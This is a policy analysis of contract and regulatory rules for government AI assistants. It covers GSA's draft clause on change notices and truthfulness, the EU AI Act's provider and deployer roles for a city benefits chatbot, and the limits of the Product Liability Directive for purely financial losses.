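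If a change increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, the contractor must report the problem within seven days of identifying it. An emergency change requires immediate notice instead, which would suit an urgent security fix.

Thirty days may not be long enough to check a new model. Alaska's court spent most of a year on final testing, though it was also refining the assistant. An agency could probably finish within a month if it already had a good set of test questions, but otherwise it would spend much of that month writing them.

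GSA also reserved the right to test assistants with its own automated questions. The March draft allowed the agency to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a test would cover the prompt, the search and the guardrails as well as the model. The government can keep its questions secret unless it relies on the results to terminate a contract.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, objected that its members could not tell in advance whether their models would pass the tests. The group accepted that companies might tune a model to questions they had seen, and proposed that GSA publish a general description of the tests when it signs a contract. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the questions would stay secret.

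### When an integrator edits a benefits assistant

Suppose a federal agency offers an assistant that answers questions about disability benefits. A main contractor holds the GSA contract, and an integrator working under that contractor wrote the system prompt. On June 1, after users complain about long answers, the integrator adds an instruction to begin with yes or no. The assistant starts telling people with part-time jobs that they do not qualify, although the rules allow them to earn up to a limit. On June 20 an agency employee notices the error, and the integrator confirms the cause that day.

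The clause covers this contract if a language model will process government data. The agency's documents, the prompt and the answers all count as government data, so the contract meets this condition even if a citizen's question does not count. The clause exempts a model embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and a model that is incidental to the purchase. Neither exception fits an assistant that the agency bought to answer questions. The first might fit some uses of Microsoft Copilot, and the Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether business software with a built-in AI assistant qualifies.

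| Required notice | Deadline | Does the edited prompt trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned material change | 30 days before the change | Arguably; the listed examples do not include prompts, but the definition of a material change is broad |
| Change that makes answers less truthful | 7 days after someone identifies it: June 27 | Yes, if the effect is material |
| Known breach of the clause | 72 hours: June 23 | Only if wrong advice breaches the duty to be truthful, or an earlier notice was due |
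| Security incident | 72 hours after discovery | No, unless someone tampered with the system |
| Emergency or unplanned change | Immediately | Possibly, if the integrator removes the instruction at once |

The first row depends on how literally one reads the draft. The Association for Competitive Technology quotes the draft's definition of a material change as "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. An instruction about the form of an answer could affect the answer's trustworthiness, as this one did. But if every edit needed 30 days' notice, the integrator would have to wait that long to make even an ordinary correction.

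The seven-day notice fits this example best. The integrator would report the problem to the main contractor, which must notify the contracting officer. That officer may work in a purchasing department and have no part in running the assistant, so someone would still have to pass the warning on to the benefits staff. The staff already know about this error, but if the integrator had found it first, they might have learned of it days later.

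Under the clause, a wrong answer to the public is not in itself a reportable incident. The clause uses the definition of an incident from a 2014 information security law, which broadly covers an unauthorized threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or a violation of the law or of security rules. An authorized edit that produces bad advice is neither. If an intruder had added the same instruction, the contractor would have had to report it within 72 hours and send daily updates, even though applicants would have received the same advice.

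The 72-hour rules could cover wrong answers, because the clause requires the model to be truthful when users ask for facts and the contractor to report "any known non-adherence". Read literally, this covers every wrong answer the contractor knows about. If a service made 13 to 27 errors a day, as GOV.UK Chat may have done in its first weeks, the contractor could have to send a stream of notices that nobody would read. The Coalition asked GSA to remove this duty or limit it to risks to government data, but that limit would exclude bad advice altogether. It would be better to limit the duty to errors that are repeated on the same subject or that could deprive someone of a benefit.

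The seven-day notice also does not cover errors present from the start, since they do not come from a change. New York's chatbot may have given its answer about tips from its first day. The clause binds contractors, not agencies, so no supplier would have had to report it if the agency's own staff had edited the prompt or let a web page go out of date. The integrator of America.gov is a White House team, so an edit by its engineers on launch day would not have required a contractor's notice either.

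None of the deadlines shortens the 19 days before anyone noticed the error. If the assistant misled 20 people a day, 380 had received the wrong answer by June 20. The government's right to run tests could have exposed the error much sooner. If the edit made one in five answers about part-time work wrong, and the agency asked ten varied questions on that subject each day, its chance of seeing at least one error on the first day would have been 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. However, the government does not have to use that right, and no one has to tell the 380 people about the error.

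### Truthfulness, neutrality and the penalty

The clause's Unbiased AI Principles are duties to be truthful and neutral, which come from Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI". The clause applies the neutrality rule to training data, retrieved documents, system prompts and other settings, so an integrator is responsible for its own configuration as well as the choice of model. GSA tightened the terms in June, and contractors must now "ensure" that they follow the principles rather than make "commercial efforts" to do so.

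The disability assistant's advice was wrong but not partisan, so the agency would have to rely on the truthfulness requirement. The Coalition objected that no language model can always be truthful, and that the clause would punish companies for a known limit of the technology. This objection is right about isolated errors but weaker for an integrator that made the assistant worse without checking the result, since a test before the edit would have taken little effort.

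The government may suspend use of the model until the contractor fixes a problem. It may also terminate the contract for cause and charge the contractor reasonable decommissioning costs (the costs of taking the system out of service). The March draft did not limit these costs or give the contractor time to fix the problem. In June, GSA added requirements that the government give written notice, explain its reasons and give the contractor an opportunity to fix the problem first.

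It did not say how long the contractor would have. The Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. That would be far too long for fixing a prompt, because the integrator can restore the old text in minutes, but a model maker might need months to correct a fault in training. The contract could set a separate period for each kind of repair and let the agency suspend the assistant in the meantime.

The integrator in the example would probably owe nothing. It removed the instruction once it knew of the error, so it did not fail to remedy the problem after notice. Even if it did owe decommissioning costs, those would cover the agency's cost of replacing a system, not an applicant's lost benefits.

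### Contractors' objections

The most serious complaint in the August comments was that many contractors have no power over the model maker. The Coalition wrote that large suppliers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate and don't sign compliance statements for individual contracts. A contractor may learn of a new model version only from published release notes. The Coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors that had made reasonable efforts to get a supplier's cooperation.

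If GSA agreed, the contractor would be safe, but the agency still would not get its warning. The Coalition also proposed, more usefully, that GSA itself negotiate government terms with the main model makers and publish a list of those that accept. GSA already buys from several of them directly or through resellers. It has far more bargaining power than a company like LawDroid, and one agreement with OpenAI could serve every contractor that uses its models.

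Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a contractor may have no agreement with the developer through which to pass down a flow-down clause. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for these developers. Speakers at the July session argued that the duties should apply to whoever handles government data.

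That argument is strong for notices of change. A contractor that runs a downloaded model on its own servers decides when to replace it, so it can give the notice without the developer's help. The argument is weaker for neutrality because, as the Association for Competitive Technology pointed out, a contractor cannot inspect the choices a developer made in training. The association feared that the clause would effectively bar open-weight models. The contractor could still test how the model behaves, which is the best evidence most buyers have for any model. A rule that accepted those tests would preserve the option of freezing a version without requiring the contractor to know how the developer had trained it.

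Small firms would also find compliance expensive. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that software can change many times a day, and that contractors would have to collect reports of those changes from all their suppliers. It expected companies to raise their prices to cover the risk of sudden termination. The group also noted that the exception for common products might exempt a famous chatbot such as ChatGPT, while a specialized model for health or finance would have to comply. Popularity would be a poor reason to exempt a product if GSA meant to protect the public from unreliable advice.

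The comments come from companies that would bear the costs, and none of these groups gave a cost figure for a typical small supplier. A narrower definition of material change would remove much of the burden. For an assistant, it might cover changes to the model version, system prompt, document set and guardrails, but not routine changes to server capacity.

### The case for a standard clause

Without a clause, each agency would have to bargain separately for ownership of its prompts, access to its logs and notice of a new model, and a small agency might not know to ask for them. GSA buys for the whole government, so a maker that refused its terms would risk losing many customers at once. The statements of compliance would also record in writing what each supplier had promised. Such a record is missing for most of the failures in New York and elsewhere.

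Officials at the July session acknowledged that the hardest problem was deciding who was responsible for each duty in a complex and changing supply chain, according to Alston & Bird. The four roles are an improvement because they are based on what each company does, so an agency can ask the host about security and the integrator about the prompt. The Coalition's complaint that contractors cannot see what model makers do is also an argument for placing duties on the makers.

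The clause fits less well with the White House's general instructions for buying AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memo M-25-22, to communicate "clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for vendors to offer advanced AI. Citing the memo, the Coalition objected that the clause does not explain what counts as data "processed by" a language model, and that officials might therefore add the clause to contracts that don't need it. The truthfulness rule is even less specific, but an agency could fix that by attaching a list of eligibility questions with correct answers, a minimum score and a deadline for repairs. Daniel Ho advised Cal Fire to set performance criteria before choosing a vendor, and that would work just as well for a federal contract.

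### What a supplier would still not pay

GSA placed its clause in the highest-ranking part of the contract so that it would override conflicting commercial terms. A contractor therefore could not use the usual disclaimer of accuracy to avoid the duty to be truthful. But the clause sets no payment for wrong advice, so the usual cap on a supplier's liability often does not conflict with it.

The government's standard terms for commercial purchases have long protected contractors too. Unless a contractor gives an express warranty, it is not liable for consequential damages from defects in what the government has accepted. Those damages might include the cost of contacting everyone the benefits assistant misled and reopening their cases. Some model makers offer customers indemnities, but these mostly concern copyright and would not cover a wrong answer about benefits.

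The decommissioning charge is the main exception. GSA lets the contracting officer set the maximum charge as a percentage of the contract's value. For a $2 million assistant with a limit of 10 percent, the contractor could owe up to $200,000. If the model maker had capped its liability at the $40,000 it charged the contractor over the past year, the contractor would have to pay the other $160,000, even if the fault lay entirely in the model.

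An agency that wants a financial remedy for errors therefore has to write one into the contract separately. The agency could hold back part of each payment until the assistant passes a test, or require the integrator to pay for corrections and notices after a serious error. A small integrator could price these duties more easily than unlimited liability for every person who reads a wrong answer.

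### In use from October 2026

When GSA published the June draft, it had not decided between formal rulemaking and a deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing rules without waiting for rulemaking. GSA's notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), described the draft as a way to gather comments first. GSA issued the clause in October as part of a policy for new contracts, as Will reported, so it was in use by December 2026.

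In July, Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to its existing schedule contracts later, through a mass update. An agency that ordered Grok in 2025 could not rely on the clause's 30-day notice until the contract behind that order included the clause. The discounted price of 42 cents is available until March 2027, and a renewal would give the agency a chance to ask for the notice, the prompts and the test results before it agrees to pay more.

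## European law: provider, deployer and the agency that changes role

GSA's clause applies to a model maker only if somebody passes its terms down the chain of contracts. The EU's 2024 AI Act assigns duties by role, so a model maker can have duties to a city it has never dealt with. An agency can also take on a role with much heavier duties just by using its assistant for a new purpose.

Suppose a city in the EU buys access to a general-purpose language model through a cloud host. A contractor writes a system prompt and sets up retrieval from the city's web pages. The city publishes the assistant under its own name, and residents ask it about parking, waste collection and housing allowance.

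### Who is the provider

The model maker is the model's provider because it developed the model and put it on the European market. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give anyone who builds on those models enough up-to-date documentation to understand what they can and cannot do. The city can ask for this documentation even though its contract is with the host. Unlike GSA's clause, the Act does not set a notice period for new versions. Makers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is among the most powerful.

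The city is probably the provider of the system, meaning the finished assistant. The Act's definition of a provider, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service "under its own name or trademark", even free of charge. The contractor built the assistant, but to the city's order and under the city's name. The city is also the deployer, because it uses the assistant under its own authority. The host has no separate role under the Act if it only runs another company's model.

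If, however, the contractor sells a standard product under its own brand, as Citibot does, the contractor is the provider and the city is only the deployer. Adding the city's logo to an ordinary assistant would probably not change these roles, because the Act's rule on rebranding covers only high-risk systems.

### Whether the contractor has made a new model

A company that alters a model can become the provider of the altered version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this case. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes the provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

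A system prompt and retrieval involve no training, so the contractor is far below the threshold. Even fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the city's own documents, would not come close to it. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens of city documents takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹, which is 100,000 times less than the threshold.

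A Commission spokesperson defended the threshold to The Stack, saying that many European businesses only adapt existing models and that a small modification should not bring "all of the obligations" of a model provider. That is fair to the contractor, which could not document training it never did. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behavior. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts about Hitler required no training. Under the Act, writing such instructions is part of building a system, which carries light duties unless the system is high-risk.

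If a maker has clearly barred its model from the EU market and someone builds it into a system there anyway, the guidelines treat whoever puts the system on the market as the provider of the model too. A city that lets its contractor download such a model could therefore have to provide documentation about training data it has never seen.

### An assistant that only explains the rules

As long as the assistant only explains rules, the city's main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the Act has required this since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirms. The notice must be clear, accessible and visible by the first interaction, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The duty belongs to the provider, so a city that commissioned its own assistant cannot leave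 it to the contractor.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, notes that fines for missing the deadline can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so the city may face a smaller penalty than a company would, or none.

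Neither duty requires the answers to be accurate. New York presented its chatbot openly as AI, so it could have met the notice requirement while telling employers to take their workers' tips. The Act requires accuracy only for high-risk systems.

### When explaining becomes assessing

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. One is evaluating, on behalf of a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, shows how the Commission would apply this to several kinds of assistant.

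| Assistant | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether a person should get unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility, even though an official decides |
| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | Its answers materially influence the decision |
| Gives an official facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It has a narrow task, and the official must review the facts |
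| Summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt | It only summarizes, and the official must review the reports |
| Suggests suitable services and pre-fills applications, using anonymized data | Outside the category | It does not evaluate eligibility |

The benefits examples do not include a chatbot that tells residents whether they qualify. If a tenant types in his rent and part-time earnings and the city's assistant replies that he cannot get housing allowance, it has evaluated his eligibility in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The city could argue that no official used the reply and that the tenant could still apply. It could also point to the Commission's treatment of credit. A tool that helps people fill in a loan application, and even tells them how an answer may affect their chances, is outside the high-risk category if it plays no part in the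 lender's assessment.

The comparison with credit favors the city, but a wrong answer can harm the tenant as much as a wrong refusal, because he may never apply and so have no decision to appeal. A city that wants to avoid high-risk status is safest if its assistant explains the income limit, declines to apply it to an individual and links to the form.

The exemption for summaries deserves more suspicion because it depends on officials reviewing the original documents. The Home Office defends its asylum summaries on the same grounds, but its pilot suggested that officials may read the originals less closely once they have a summary. The AI Act is not part of British law, but the same behavior in the EU would undermine the condition for the exemption. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) wants authorities to apply the exemptions narrowly and monitor how providers use them. A provider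 that relies on an exemption must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

These examples are drafts. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### How a city changes role

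Article 25 lists three ways for a deployer or another company to become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its name on one already on the market, modify one substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third can happen without any change to the software.

If the city had bought a standard assistant from the contractor, it would have been only a deployer. Its role would change if, in 2028, its housing office started pasting applications into the assistant and asking which tenants qualify. Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs similarly extended a general chat tool to medical notes. By changing the assistant's purpose, the city would become the provider of a high-risk system and owe all the provider's duties for it. The contractor would no longer be the provider of that system.

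The contractor, as the first provider, would then have to help the city. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, requires the first provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. New York's officials would have needed a list of known failures from their suppliers. But the first provider does not have to provide any of this if it "clearly specified" that its system was not to become high-risk, so one sentence in its terms could leave the city to meet all the duties without that help.

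Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) looks instead at the user, who chooses the purpose of tools like Copilot or ChatGPT and so may take on the provider's obligations. Both readings could apply to the same product, and the city might not know which did until a regulator had compared the sales material with the contract.

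The model maker is a separate case because it supplied a component and was never the provider of the assistant. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including the model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The city has a contract only with the host, and the text leaves unclear whether the host's promises would be enough or whether the maker itself must sign an agreement. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. A city that downloads an open-weight model for a high-risk assistant may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has had no contact with. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could resolve both problems.

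### What high-risk status adds

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, make it record events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. Before release, the provider must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For benefits systems, it can do this without an outside inspector. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell the people affected that AI is helping to decide their case. Unlike the Home Office, a European benefits office with a high-risk system would have to tell applicants about it. This duty would not help someone whose file went through an exempt summary tool.

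Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. They have to describe who will be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do if it does. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until January 15, 2027, and agencies will have to send their assessment results to a national supervisor.

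A provider must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone may have died because of the system. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. An incident also counts if the system caused the harm indirectly, for example through an official who followed its recommendation.

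The European list of reportable incidents is much wider than the one in California's SB 53, which covers only catastrophic failures and a few others, but it does not include financial loss. If the city's assistant misread the income limit and recommended refusing 40 families, the city would have to report the error only if the refusals breached a fundamental-rights obligation. Such a breach is plausible if most of the families were foreign, but doubtful if the error was random.

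As both provider and deployer, the city would be reporting its own failure. Until it has told the authority, the city must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This rule would discourage unexplained changes like those America.gov's answers suggested. The Act does not require the city to tell the model maker. If the model maker had also built the assistant, as with a ChatGPT subscription, the report would normally go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

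### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The "digital omnibus", officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Provider and deployer | Since February 2, 2025; the omnibus weakened it |
| Document a model for those who build on it | Model maker | Since August 2, 2025; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
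| Tell users they are dealing with AI | Provider of the system | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Mark generated text | Provider of the system | Since August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for older systems |
| Oversight, logs and testing for high-risk benefits systems | Provider and deployer | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
| Impact assessment | Public deployer | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
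| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | Provider and deployer | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The omnibus postponed Article 25, so until December 2027 the city cannot become the provider of a high-risk system by changing its assistant's purpose. The omnibus did not postpone the article on serious incidents, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which benefits systems are high-risk do not apply until the same date.

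The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The standards would set out in detail how a provider should comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026. Without the standards, a small contractor would have struggled to comply. The delay leaves benefit applicants without the safeguards for 16 more months.

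The last row of the table could matter more, because it rewards agencies for launching early. If the city puts an eligibility assistant into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it has until August 2030 to comply. An agency may find it hard to use that extra time with a language model, because makers retire their models and the city would have to replace the one it uses. The omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design, though few changes to an assistant seem bigger.

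### The model clauses for public buyers

A city that doesn't want to wait for 2027 can put similar duties in its contracts. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission has written model contractual clauses for AI, based on terms that Amsterdam developed in 2018. The current version, from March 2025, has one set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for the rest. Both are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to its main contract.

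The supplier's duties in the high-risk set closely follow the Act. The supplier must manage risks, document the system and its data, provide logs and a way for people to oversee the system, reach the agreed level of accuracy, correct faults and cooperate with audits. It must also help the city explain to an individual how the system reached a particular result. That explanation would help the tenant more than the notice that he was talking to AI.

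The buyer must define the intended purpose and fill in the annexes, which specify the documents, accuracy targets and oversight measures. If an agency leaves the accuracy target vague, the supplier's commitment will be vague too. The agency is also responsible for the data it supplies and keeps its own legal duties as a deployer. The clauses leave payment, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, so they set no fixed sum that a supplier would owe for breaching them.

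The clauses do not bind a model maker that has no contract with the city, and they have no equivalent of GSA's separate flow-down terms for each role. In the invented case, the city has one contract with the contractor and another with the host. If it attaches the clauses only to the first, the contractor can argue that it promised a good prompt and a good search but not a good model, while the host's standard terms govern the model. The city would do better to make the contractor responsible for the whole assistant, including the choice of model, and to ask the host for notice of new versions.

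The high-risk clauses also assume that the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer, but a city that commissions an assistant under its own name is both. The city can pay the contractor to do the provider's work, but the regulator will still hold the city responsible for it. The exception may be a city that has only put its name on an existing high-risk product, because Article 25 lets the parties to a rebranding allocate the obligations differently.

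### Whether the city should carry the duties

The case for making the city responsible is that it knows the benefits rules, writes the pages and decides what the assistant is for. A model maker on another continent cannot know that the income limit for housing allowance changed in January. Residents and regulators also have one party to approach, just as Jake Moffatt could pursue Air Canada without finding out who had written its chatbot.

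However, the city is responsible for a model it cannot inspect. This is the "accountability horizon" that Cobbe and colleagues described, and the Act only partly removes it. The omnibus specifies what the first provider must share and allows fines for companies that don't cooperate, but a supplier that rules out high-risk uses still avoids the duty to share. An agency should treat that exclusion as a warning and not use an assistant to decide benefits if the supplier won't support that use.

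*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the impact assessment is a minimum, so a country can require stricter checks before a public body uses AI. Countries cannot add to providers' duties, however, because those are fully harmonized. If that is right, a national parliament worried about bad advice could tighten the rules for its cities but not for the companies that supply them.

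### Compensation and the Product Liability Directive

Suppose the assistant's answer to the tenant was wrong. He could have received €150 a month but waited eight months to apply, and the city does not pay arrears, so he has lost €1,200. The AI Act provides for fines and lets him complain to a regulator, but it gives him no right to compensation.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people in his position sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called this a strategic mistake. Business groups had argued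 that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough.

The directive would have helped the tenant less than its supporters sometimes implied. Its disclosure rule was for high-risk systems, and an assistant that explains rules is probably not one. He would still have had to show that the city was at fault and that his country's law compensates this kind of financial loss. The directive would have mainly helped claimants who could prove carelessness but not how it had produced the answer.

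The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A disclaimer cannot exclude liability. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so an injured person could sue the model maker directly, even without a contract between them.

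The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Result of a wrong answer | Covered if the assistant was defective? |
|---|---|
| A resident drinks contaminated water that the assistant called safe, and falls ill | Yes, including lost earnings |
| A resident follows its instructions for a water valve and floods a private home | Yes, because the damage is to private property |
| Its upload tool corrupts a family's documents | Yes, unless the family used them for work |
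| The tenant misses €1,200 in housing allowance | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It reveals private details or discriminates | Not by itself |

The preamble lists "pure economic loss" among the harms that do not trigger liability on their own. The tenant lost money, but he was not injured and his property and data were not damaged. If the water had made him ill, the directive would have covered his lost wages, because they would have resulted from an injury.

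Even the claims in the first two rows are uncertain. The preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company sued over the contaminated water would cite that case. The resident would reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while an assistant is software designed to produce it, so a wrong answer is a malfunction. The resident's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet had to decide between the two under the new directive.

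The city might also escape a claim because the directive covers products supplied or put into use in the course of a commercial activity, and a free public service may not qualify. The injured resident would have better prospects against the contractor and the model maker, which are plainly in business. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

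Defenders of the limit on financial losses worry about unlimited liability, since one error can reach thousands of tenants. Strict liability on that scale might make suppliers refuse to build benefits assistants. But the limit also keeps the directive from covering the most likely harm from an assistant that explains benefits, so the tenant would have to rely on his country's rules about wrong official advice. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not help him prove what the assistant had told him, because it covers only high-risk systems and he waited eight months.
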